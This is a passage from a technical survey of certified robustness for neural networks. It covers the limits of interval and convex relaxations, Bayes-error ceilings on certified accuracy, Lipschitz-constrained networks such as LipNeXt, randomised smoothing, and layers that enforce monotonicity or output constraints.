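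The two properties don't fully predict the results. On CIFAR-10, hBox did worst even though it has low sensitivity. On a small network for FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, CROWN-IBP slightly beat IBP (41.1% to 40.4%) despite having both faults. Jovanović and colleagues also modified the relaxations to try to correct the faults, but improving one property often worsened another, and no modification outperformed IBP.

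Later research suggests that better optimisation can overcome the paradox. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the example with max(0, x + w) + 1, averaging the bound over changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the jump into a slope. The averaged bound is about 0.98 at w = −0.2, 0.85 at −0.1 and 0.54 at 0, so the gradient now reflects the drop before w reaches the jump. One version estimates the slope from many random changes, without computing gradients. Another averages gradients and is much faster. With tight relaxations, the method outperformed the leading alternatives in many settings when all used the same network architecture. Kaulen and colleagues compared only methods based on IBP, so their fronts do not test this claim.

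### What theory allows and what it rules out

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that a suitable network exists, whether or not gradient descent can find it. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any allowed error δ above zero, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box inside the input set, IBP's bounds on the network's output are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. So if a classifier is robust on some boxes but IBP cannot prove it, another network gives the same answers on those boxes and does have an IBP proof.

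The proof cuts the range of f into thin slices and builds each slice from small bumps placed on a fine grid of inputs. Capping each slice at a fixed height keeps IBP's errors from building up. The theorem puts no limit on the size of the network. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a grid with only two points per number would have 2³⁰⁷² points. Baader and colleagues left open how large such a network has to be and how hard it is to find by training.

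Mirman and colleagues proved a limit of interval bound propagation (IBP) using three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network's output must be positive around the middle point and negative around the outer two, and IBP must prove this at every radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbouring points. No ReLU network of any size or shape meets both requirements.

The output must be positive just below x = 1 and negative just above it, so it is exactly 0 at x = 1, and likewise at x = −1. Mirman and colleagues showed that when a network gives the same output at two points on a line, IBP's limits for some interval strictly between those points include that output. The limits for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore include 0, so IBP cannot prove that the output is positive there.

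This does not contradict the theorem from 2019, which lets the network depend on the radius. IBP can prove one network correct for a radius of 0.99 and another for 0.999, but no single network works for every radius below 1. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 fix one radius in advance, so the three-point theorem is weak evidence about the accuracy lost on them, although Mirman and colleagues offer it as an explanation.

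They also proved a limit for a fixed radius α, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points are 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. With at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (nine for α = 0.5), IBP cannot prove any such network robust at radius α. Robust networks with one hidden layer do exist for these points, so the limit comes from IBP.

Tighter relaxations help, but they also have limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which continuous piecewise-linear functions a network can represent with bounds that are exact on every box. With one input, IBP can be exact for any such function that only rises or only falls, but not for some simple convex ones, such as |x|. Two versions of CROWN, each of which always uses the same lower line, can be exact for all the convex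 ones. So can the triangle relaxation, which uses both lower lines at once and is the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately. Relaxations that consider several neurons together can be exact for every continuous piecewise-linear function with one input.

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails to bound max(x, y) exactly. The obvious network computes y + max(0, x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on the output, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, whereas the true maximum is 1. By the theorem, no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) avoids this kind of error on every box, because near some point where x = y, every such network reduces to the same simple form and has the same problem.

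The theorem assumes exact bounds, a network that computes max(x, y) exactly, and no splitting into cases. Dropping any of these assumptions changes the result. The 2019 theorem shows that a larger network can approximate both the function and its exact bounds as closely as one likes. Branch-and-bound can split on the one neuron. The output is then x when x ≥ y and y otherwise, so the bound is 1 in both cases. The limit matters more during training, when there is usually no time for splitting. Baader and colleagues suggest that training may need relaxations that handle several neurons together.

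### How much of the loss comes from the task

These theorems don't establish what accuracy is possible on real images. One way to break down the loss is to separate test images that have actual counterexamples from those that only lack a proof. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a network at 2/255 with De Palma and colleagues' settings for MTL-IBP. It classified 80.0% of the test images correctly, and an attack failed to change the correct answer for 68.8% of all test images. De Palma and colleagues had proved robustness for 63.2% with their own network. Assuming that the two networks behave alike, a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by at most about 5.5 points. The other 11 points between ordinary and certified accuracy are real failures of the network. Its ordinary accuracy is also 15 points below that of the best ordinary classifiers, though these don't share its small architecture.

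Some failures may be unavoidable because the images are ambiguous. If a blurred photograph of an animal's back has a 0.7 probability of showing a cat and a 0.3 probability of showing a dog, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all images is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the task.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that robustness raises the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve. Requiring a constant answer around each image effectively spreads its label over the surrounding box, so labels from different classes can overlap. Zhang and Sun prove that the Bayes error of this blurred task is at least as high as that of the original.

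A task with one input variable shows how this can happen even when no label is uncertain. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the correct label changes at 0. A classifier that changes its answer at 0 is always correct, but if the radius is 0.1, it is not robust for any x between −0.1 and 0.1, which is 10% of the inputs. Moving the threshold doesn't reduce this loss. If the data contained no inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the loss would be zero. The loss therefore depends on how close inputs of different classes are.

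Zhang and Sun calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. They compare this limit with a best result of 62.84%, which was SABR's score at radius 2/255, so the limit presumably applies to that radius. If so, MTL-IBP's 64.5% in the newer comparison is only three percentage points below the limit.

This ceiling is much less certain than a theorem because calculating it requires the true distribution of images in each class, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun estimate that distribution by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known image and adds up the bumps. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so the known images cover very little of the space, and the estimated overlap between classes can depend heavily on the shape of the bumps.

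The other reason is that their main theorem uses a stricter definition of robustness than the benchmarks do. The classifier must match the true label of every image in the box, and an image counts as an error if its label is uncertain at all. Suppose 20% of images have a 90% chance of one label and a 10% chance of another, and the rest have certain labels. The Bayes error is 2%, but the theorem puts the robust error at 20% or more. A benchmark compares every answer in the box with the one label recorded for the original image, so a classifier that always gives the more likely label could be certified on 98% of images. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that certified accuracy as usually measured can exceed their limit, and they derive a separate formula for the usual definition. That formula also depends on the estimated distribution.

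Other evidence suggests that the task accounts for less of the loss at 2/255. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its Bayes error is probably below 5%. Zhang and Sun also prove a simpler limit, that the robust error for k classes is at least k/(k − 1) times the Bayes error. With ten classes and a Bayes error of 5%, this rules out only certified accuracies above 94.4%. Most of the gap between that figure and 67.49% therefore comes from the estimate of how close the classes are to each other. In their hand check, Afzal and colleagues also found that few of the counterexamples for a CIFAR-10 network were ambiguous, which suggests that a better classifier could label most of them correctly.

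The task itself must limit accuracy more as the radius grows, since larger boxes make inputs from more classes overlap. A weaker guarantee reduces the loss of accuracy. Probabilistic robustness allows wrong answers on a small share of the box, and *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that the minimum error under this guarantee corresponds to the minimum error under full robustness over a much smaller box.

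## Networks with a limited rate of change

Even after certified training, proving robustness for each new image can be slow. Another approach is to limit how fast the network's scores can change anywhere in the input space. An engineer who knows that limit can prove that an answer is robust with one subtraction and one division.

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For any inputs x and x′,

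‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

where F(x) is the list of class scores. The results below measure distance in the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each number, add the squares and take the square root. The inputs within a given radius of an image therefore form a ball, whereas interval-based training uses boxes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 36/255 permits a change of 36 brightness steps in one of the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, or about 0.65 steps in all of them at once.

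### From a score gap to a proof

Suppose a classifier gives its top class a score of 2.0 and the runner-up 0.6. Its answer changes only if the gap of 1.4 closes. The smallest change that closes it moves both scores to 1.3, so each moves by 0.7, and the list of scores moves by √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.99. If L is 1, the scores cannot move further than the input does, so every image less than 0.99 away gets the same answer. In general,

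certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

A large gap does not guarantee a large radius, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the gap and L by ten. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of research on these networks, illustrates this with a CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network gave the correct class a lead of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erased it. A network with a limited constant had a certified radius of about 0.24.

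The certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network misclassifies an image with high confidence, the formula guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer for all nearby images.

### Why multiplying layer norms fails

The formula needs L or an upper bound on it. A matrix stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, and a ReLU never stretches them, so the product of all the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on L. For ordinary networks this bound is far too high, because it assumes that the same change to the input gets the maximum stretch in every layer.

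The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than a network's true Lipschitz constant. In one network with two inputs, the first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1. After a ReLU, the second layer multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. But the network returns max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), so its true constant is 1. Using the product in the formula gives the scores 2.0 and 0.6 a radius of 0.0099 instead of 0.99. Ten such pairs of layers would give a product of 10²⁰.

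Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, gives much tighter bounds than the product, but in their training method the time for this step grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Even the exact constant may give tiny radii because, as Brau and colleagues point out, ordinary training does nothing to keep the boundaries between classes away from the images.

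### Layers that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every length. Its spectral norm is therefore 1, and so is the product of the norms of any number of orthogonal layers. This product is an exact bound for the linear layers, because none of them changes the length of any vector.

ReLU prevents this because it reduces some changes to zero. Suppose a network should compute |x|. Its first layer turns x into the pair x/√2 and −x/√2, which has the same length as x. The ReLU sets one of the two to zero, and a last layer that multiplies both by 1/√2 and adds them returns |x|/2. The layer norms give L ≤ 1, but the output changes at only half that rate, so any score gap is half as wide as it could be.

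GroupSort, an activation that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2019, sorts neuron values within small groups. Sorting reorders the entries of a vector, which preserves the vector's length. GroupSort maps the pair x/√2 and −x/√2 to |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then produces exactly |x|.

Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal while it changes them. The earliest method that Brau and colleagues describe, Parseval Networks, adds a penalty to the loss for any departure from orthogonality, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so. Later methods compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. In two dimensions, for instance, training can set an angle t to any value, and the layer rotates its input by t. Every training step has to run this formula and differentiate through it in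 every layer, which adds computation.

Researchers are still uncertain how much these limits restrict what a network can compute. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every function with the same Lipschitz limit, but their proof uses a different norm from the one in the certificate. In 2025 Murari and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. According to Brau and colleagues, all such proofs cover networks with a single output, and nobody knows whether they extend to networks with several, such as a ten-class classifier, which has ten outputs.

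### Choosing the constant

Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant L gives useful certified radii only if training also produces wide gaps between the correct class's score and the highest other score. One suitable loss is max(0, √2 × L × ε − gap), which is zero once the gap is large enough to certify the image at radius ε.

With cross-entropy, the choice of L matters a great deal. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained similar CIFAR-10 networks with different constants:

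| L | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |

With L = 128, a network can reach a gap of 5 within a distance of 0.03. The loss is then very low even for images right beside a boundary, so training barely moves the boundary away from them. With L = 1, the same gap takes a distance of at least 3.5. The loss therefore stays high even for correctly classified images, and training keeps widening their gaps at the expense of images that are harder to classify. An ordinary network reached 93.0% accuracy in the same experiments, but without a certificate.

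### Why standard attention does not fit

Most large AI models are transformers, which rely on attention layers. An attention layer receives a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on the products of pairs of tokens, so the input partly determines the matrix that the layer applies to it. As a result, the layer's rate of change has no upper limit.

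An attention layer's rate of change can be arbitrarily large, even with only three tokens of one number each. Let the tokens be x, s and −s, and let the layer average them, weighting each by the exponential of its product with x. At x = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in x shifts weight from −s to s, and the output changes at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Pixel values are bounded, which limits the rate for an image, but the limit can be far too high for a useful certificate.

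Some researchers have replaced the product of two tokens with the negative squared distance between them. This gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer replaces every component of the transformer with one that has a finite constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

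### LipNeXt: a billion parameters without attention

Networks with a limited rate of change stayed small for years, and larger ones brought little improvement. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) attribute this mainly to the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal. Their network uses the overall layout of modern image networks but leaves out attention and convolutions.

Their first change is to the training step. An ordinary step adds a small matrix to the weights, and the sum is generally not orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies the weights by a small rotation instead:

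W ← W × exp(A)

where A comes from the gradient and is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. The set of all orthogonal matrices is a curved surface called the orthogonal manifold, and these updates move along it.

Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, but the steps are small, so the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are enough. For a rotation by 0.01 radians in two dimensions, using only I + A would stretch the weights by 0.005% per step, which compounds to 65% over 10,000 steps. Adding A²/2 reduces the total to about 0.001%. Hu and colleagues use more terms for larger steps, and at the end of each pass through the data they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10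 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

The second change concerns how the network combines neighbouring pixels. In a convolution, each new pixel is a weighted sum of nearby ones. Take a row of pixels and a convolution with two weights, a and b. A single pixel of brightness 1 becomes two pixels, a and b, so preserving the row's length requires a² + b² = 1. Two adjacent pixels of brightness 1 become a, a + b and b. The squared length was 2 and is now 2 + 2ab, so a or b must be zero. The convolution can then only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. Hu and colleagues state this as a theorem for any convolution on a single channel, which is one of the many values the network keeps for each position. Their proof skips a step, and the theorem fails for some convolutions as wide as the image, but it holds for the small ones that image networks use.

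LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. Each block works as follows:

1. It adds a learned value to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix.
3. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions. Pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other, which preserves length.
4. It mixes the channels again with orthogonal matrices and adds a bias.
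5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Removing the shifts lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz-limited networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each pair of numbers gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

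| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

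Hu and colleagues emphasise the gain of 8 points in certified accuracy at radius 1, but the only earlier network in that comparison is about 40 times smaller. At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images. It beats the BRONet that does use them by only 0.5 points, despite having 23 times as many parameters. The improvement in ordinary accuracy is clearer. Training is also fast for a model of this size. One pass through ImageNet took the billion-parameter model 8.9 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

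Certified accuracy was still rising slowly at the largest size. On a subset of 400 classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, certified accuracy began to fall as models grew unless they had more training data. With generated images, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% accuracy and certified 81.7% of images at radius 36/255. More data may not help indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

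These results can be roughly compared with those of certified training, because a large enough ball contains a whole box. On CIFAR-10, the ball of radius 108/255 contains the box in which every number may change by 1.95/255. The same LipNeXt certified 55.8% of images for that ball, and therefore for that box. MTL-IBP certified 64.5% for a box of 2/255, without generated images. So certified training gives stronger results for boxes, but LipNeXt needs only one run of the network per image.

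All these certificates assume that L is at most 1, but rounding in computer arithmetic can violate that assumption. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, so Brau and colleagues caution that its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. Other networks estimate their layer norms with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate of L too low and the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the code of GloRo, an earlier method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

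### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a limited rate of change without restricting the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs any chosen classifier on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original network.

A classifier with a flat boundary shows where the radius comes from. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side of the boundary, the image must lie 1.28σ from it, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 this is a distance of 0.64, and the majority flips only when the image has moved that far. For a boundary of any other shape, the same 90% vote cannot flip sooner. Cohen and colleagues (2019) gave the general formula:

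radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations (0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28). Brau and colleagues show that this is the Lipschitz certificate in another form. Once converted by Φ⁻¹, each vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any original classifier.

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares, so the method estimates them from a sample and uses a lower limit for p_A. The table uses σ = 0.5 and a 0.1% risk that the limit is wrong, and it shows the best possible case, in which every noisy copy gets the same vote.

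| Noisy copies | Lower limit for the vote share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |

Certifying a large radius therefore takes thousands of runs of the network per image, and the certificate may still be false in up to one case in 1,000. Hu and colleagues consider even this risk unacceptable where security is critical. They add that smoothing takes so much computation that most researchers test it on at most 1,000 images. *RRISE* (2026) describes ways to reduce the number of runs, such as using fewer noisy copies for easy images, but these methods still run the network on noisy copies of each new input.

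The formula works for any classifier, but an ordinary one often fails on noisy images, and the vote is then too close to certify much. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that the method typically requires training on noisy images, which reduces ordinary accuracy. A separate model can instead remove the noise before classification. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), smoothing with such additions works on larger datasets and models than exact methods do and seems to give higher certified accuracy.

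*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compared a Lipschitz-limited network with smoothing on street scenes, where every pixel is assigned a class. At a radius of 0.17, the Lipschitz-limited network certified 77.3% of pixels in about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing an ordinary network certified 84.8% with 120 noisy copies of each image, but took about 63 seconds. With 60 copies it certified only 38.9%. When both certificates were applied to the same Lipschitz-limited network on a different dataset, smoothing needed more than 1,000 copies to do better. This suggests that smoothing's advantage on the street scenes came mostly from the ordinary network's higher accuracy.

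### Whether the property is too narrow

A limit on the rate of change is a narrow guarantee. A network that returns the same scores for every input has a constant of zero but is useless. No value of L can express a rule such as φ₂ for ACAS Xu. L limits how fast the output changes but not in which direction, so it cannot ensure monotonicity. Straight-line distance is also a poor measure of similarity, because moving a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can greatly change its pixel values.

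However, a known constant can turn a finite set of tests into a proof of another property. Suppose an engineer rescales the five ACAS Xu inputs so that each runs from 0 to 1 within the input set of φ₂, and tests every combination of 11 evenly spaced values of each. There are 161,051 test points, and no input is further than 0.112 from the nearest one. The difference between two scores changes by at most √2 × L times the distance. If L is 1 in these units and some turn scores at least 0.16 higher than "clear of conflict" at every test point, φ₂ holds for every input in the set. The number of test points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method is infeasible for images.

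Researchers have also extended the certificate beyond single labels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure the distance between two texts, and therefore the radius, by the number of edits. Massena and colleagues bound the share of polyp pixels that a network could miss in images from inside the bowel. Their guarantee is weak so far, because at a radius of 0.1 the network might miss up to 61.2% of those pixels.

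In other applications, the limit itself is the requirement. Massi and colleagues simulate audio circuits with a calculation that repeats until its values settle. The values are certain to settle if the calculation has a Lipschitz constant below 1, which means that each round brings any two sets of values closer together. Ul Abdeen and colleagues note that control engineers can also use a tight bound on a network's Lipschitz constant to prove that a system it controls remains stable.

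## Networks that satisfy a constraint whatever their weights

Lipschitz-limited layers keep the rate at which a network's output changes with its input below a fixed limit, whatever values the weights take. A property that follows from a network's structure in this way is guaranteed by construction. It holds throughout training, even for the random initial weights, whereas a verifier's proof covers only one finished network and no longer applies after further training.

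Some standard components guarantee simple constraints whatever the network's weights. As Min and Azizan (2024) note in *HardNet*, a sigmoid keeps an output between fixed limits, and a softmax layer always returns positive numbers that add up to 1. Engineers usually need rules specific to their application, which take more work to guarantee.

### Monotone networks

Suppose a larger house should never get a lower predicted price. A network can learn this rule from counterexamples, but it is guaranteed to satisfy the rule if all its weights are zero or more and its activation functions never decrease as their input increases. Raising an input then cannot lower any value in the first layer, so it cannot lower any value in later layers, including the output. The biases can take any value. The usual way to train such a network, described in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor,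 Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025), is to have gradient descent adjust an unrestricted number v for each weight and to use |v| or v² as the weight.

Often the rule applies to only some inputs. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a design by Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) that handles this in the first layer. Weights from an input that should raise the output are non-negative, weights from an input that should lower it are non-positive, and the remaining inputs have unrestricted weights. All weights in later layers are non-negative.

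With ReLU, this restriction is severely limiting because the network can only compute convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. The function max(0, z) is convex, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. Many monotone relationships are not convex. For instance, a price may rise with size, but more and more slowly.

*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) uses √x on the interval from 0 to 1 as an example. No ReLU network with non-negative weights, however large, can approximate √x with an error below 1/8 across the whole interval, because every such network computes a convex function. If a convex function g is always within e of √x, then g is at most e at x = 0 and at most 1 + e at x = 1. A convex function lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points, so g is at most 1/4 + e at x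 = 1/4. But √(1/4) is 1/2, so g must also be at least 1/2 − e there, which means e is at least 1/8.

One remedy is to use activations that are not convex. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers are enough to approximate any continuous monotone function on a box if each neuron outputs 1 when its input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. However, this step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train the network. Programmers have therefore used smooth versions such as the sigmoid. These flatten at both ends, which can make training very slow, and they limit how high or low the output can go.

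Sartor and colleagues showed that ReLU-like functions also work, provided that the layers alternate between max(0, z), which bends upwards, and its mirror image min(0, z), which bends downwards. Four layers are again enough. They proved the same for plain ReLU when all the weights are zero or less. For example,

net(x) = 0.5 − max(0, 0.5 − x)

has a weight of −1 in each of its two layers. The two sign changes cancel, so the output never falls. It equals x up to 0.5 and then stays at 0.5, which no convex function can do.

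These results leave open how large the network has to be. Mikulincer and Reichman constructed a monotone function of d inputs for which the restriction to non-negative weights greatly increases the required size. An unrestricted network of step-function neurons can approximate the function with a number of neurons that grows as a power of d, but with non-negative weights the number must grow exponentially in a power of d. They built the function from a known hard problem about logic circuits, so their result does not show that monotone networks for everyday tasks need to be so large.

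Monotonicity can also follow from an equation inside the network. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi, 2026) describes a layer that computes how much of a limited resource stays free when several consumers compete for it. Adding more of any consumer always lowers the free amount, however the layer is trained.

### Layers that correct the output

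Many rules limit the output directly, and a final layer can enforce them without restricting the rest of the network. If the allowed outputs form a convex set with flat sides and finitely many corners, each one is a weighted average of the corners. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks* (2020) uses this to keep a controller's actions within safe limits. The number of corners can be a problem, since a box that limits 20 outputs has more than a million.

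Another approach is projection, which moves a forbidden output to the nearest allowed point. For a single linear inequality a·y ≤ b, the answer has a simple formula:

corrected y = y − a × max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

If y already satisfies the inequality, the maximum is zero and y is unchanged. Otherwise, y moves straight to the boundary. Both a and b may depend on the input x.

Min and Azizan give an example with two outputs and the rule y₁ ≥ x × y₂. In the form above, a is (−1, x) and b is 0. Suppose x = 1 and the network returns (3, 5), which breaks the rule:

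1. a·y = −3 + 5 = 2, so the violation is 2.
2. ‖a‖² = 1 + 1 = 2, so the layer subtracts a once.
3. The corrected output is (3, 5) − (−1, 1) = (4, 4), which satisfies the rule exactly.

If x is 2 and the network again returns (3, 5), the same formula gives (4.4, 2.2).

With several inequalities, finding the nearest allowed point generally requires an optimisation for each input. HardNet, Min and Azizan's method, avoids this by accepting a point that may not be the nearest. Let each row of a matrix A hold the coefficients of one constraint, and let l and u be the lower and upper limits on Ay. The corrected output is

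y + A⁺ × (max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u))

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. If no row of A is a combination of the others, multiplying A by A⁺ gives the identity matrix. Each violated constraint therefore lands exactly on its limit, and the others keep their values. Take the rules y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and an output of (2, −3), which breaks only the first. HardNet lowers y₁ to 1 and keeps the sum at −1, which gives (1, −2). The nearest allowed point is (1, −3).

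The condition on the rows means there can be no more rows than outputs. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the condition isn't met, HardNet's correction can land outside the allowed set. For example, if a single output y must satisfy y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 3, an output of 2 needs a correction of 1 for the first rule and 0 for the second. The pseudoinverse averages these to 0.5, so the corrected output is 1.5, which still breaks the first rule.

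CAffNet accepts any number of linear inequality constraints. When an output breaks one, CAffNet considers every combination of constraints no larger than the number of outputs. For each combination, it computes a point where all of those constraints hold with equality, and discards the point if it breaks any other constraint. It then returns the remaining point closest to the original output. Zhao and colleagues proved that at least one point always remains if some output satisfies all the constraints. But with 10 outputs and 20 constraints, CAffNet has to consider 616,665 combinations.

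Min and Azizan proved that HardNet, with its correction layer, can approximate any function that satisfies the constraints about as well as the same network could without the layer. The layer is differentiable almost everywhere, so training can take the correction into account.

In one of their experiments, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target without hitting two obstacles. For each obstacle, a barrier function assigns every state a number that is nonnegative only where the vehicle is safe, and a rule limits how fast this number may fall. The rule is a linear inequality on the controls whose coefficients depend on the vehicle's state. The table gives the average cost of the journeys, where lower is better, and the average of the largest violations.

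| Controller | Cost | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Network without constraints | 422 | 157.6 |
| Network trained with penalties | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 |
| Fixed controller, corrected at each step | 948 | 0 |

Only the last two controllers always obeyed the rules, and HardNet's cost was 45% lower. The comparison somewhat favors HardNet, because the fixed controller was designed without considering the obstacles and was not trained to reduce the cost. Training may therefore explain as much of the difference as the layer does.

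HardNet also learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables. Its solutions satisfied all the constraints and scored −14.10 on average, against −14.28 for a conventional solver (lower is better). HardNet took 6.7 milliseconds and the solver took 1,182. Training HardNet took 17 times as long as training an unconstrained network.

### POLICE: a region where the network is linear

Output layers constrain each answer separately. POLICE, which Balestriero and LeCun (2022) introduced in *POLICE*, instead controls the shape of the function over a whole region of inputs. It forces a ReLU network to be affine there, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The engineer describes the region by its corners, and POLICE processes the network one layer at a time:

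1. It computes each neuron's value before the ReLU at every corner.
2. It finds the sign that this value has at most of the corners.
3. It shifts the neuron's bias just far enough to give all the corners that sign.
4. It passes the corners through the adjusted layer and continues with the next one.

Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1 and a neuron computes max(0, 2x − 0.5). Before the ReLU, its value is −0.5 at x = 0 and 1.5 at x = 1. POLICE breaks this tie between signs in favour of the positive one and raises the bias by 0.5, which gives max(0, 2x), equal to 2x throughout the region. Once each neuron is on at every corner or off at every corner, it stays that way throughout the region, so the whole network is affine there. POLICE repeats this procedure at each training step, so the guarantee holds for any weights.

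An affine function on a flat-sided region has its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove a limit on the output. If a particular turn in ACAS Xu scores at least as high as "clear of conflict" at all 32 corners of φ₂'s input set, the rule holds for the whole set. But POLICE doesn't ensure that the scores at the corners meet this condition, so training has to achieve that, usually with a penalty, and someone has to check the result.

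The number of corners makes this infeasible for images. Robustness properties and the ACAS Xu rules use boxes, and a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Balestriero and LeCun state that the computation grows in proportion to the number of corners. They argue that high dimension will often be harmless, because a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) has only one more corner than it has dimensions. In their timings on simplexes with up to 3,072 inputs, POLICE slowed training by a factor of 1.4 to 6.6.

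Enclosing the box in a simplex reduces the number of corners but makes the region far too large. If each pixel may vary over an interval of 2/255, one simplex that contains the box has only 785 corners, but it lets each pixel vary 784 times as much as the box does, which is about six times the full range from black to white. The network would have to be affine over a huge variety of images, which removes most of the reason for using a neural network.

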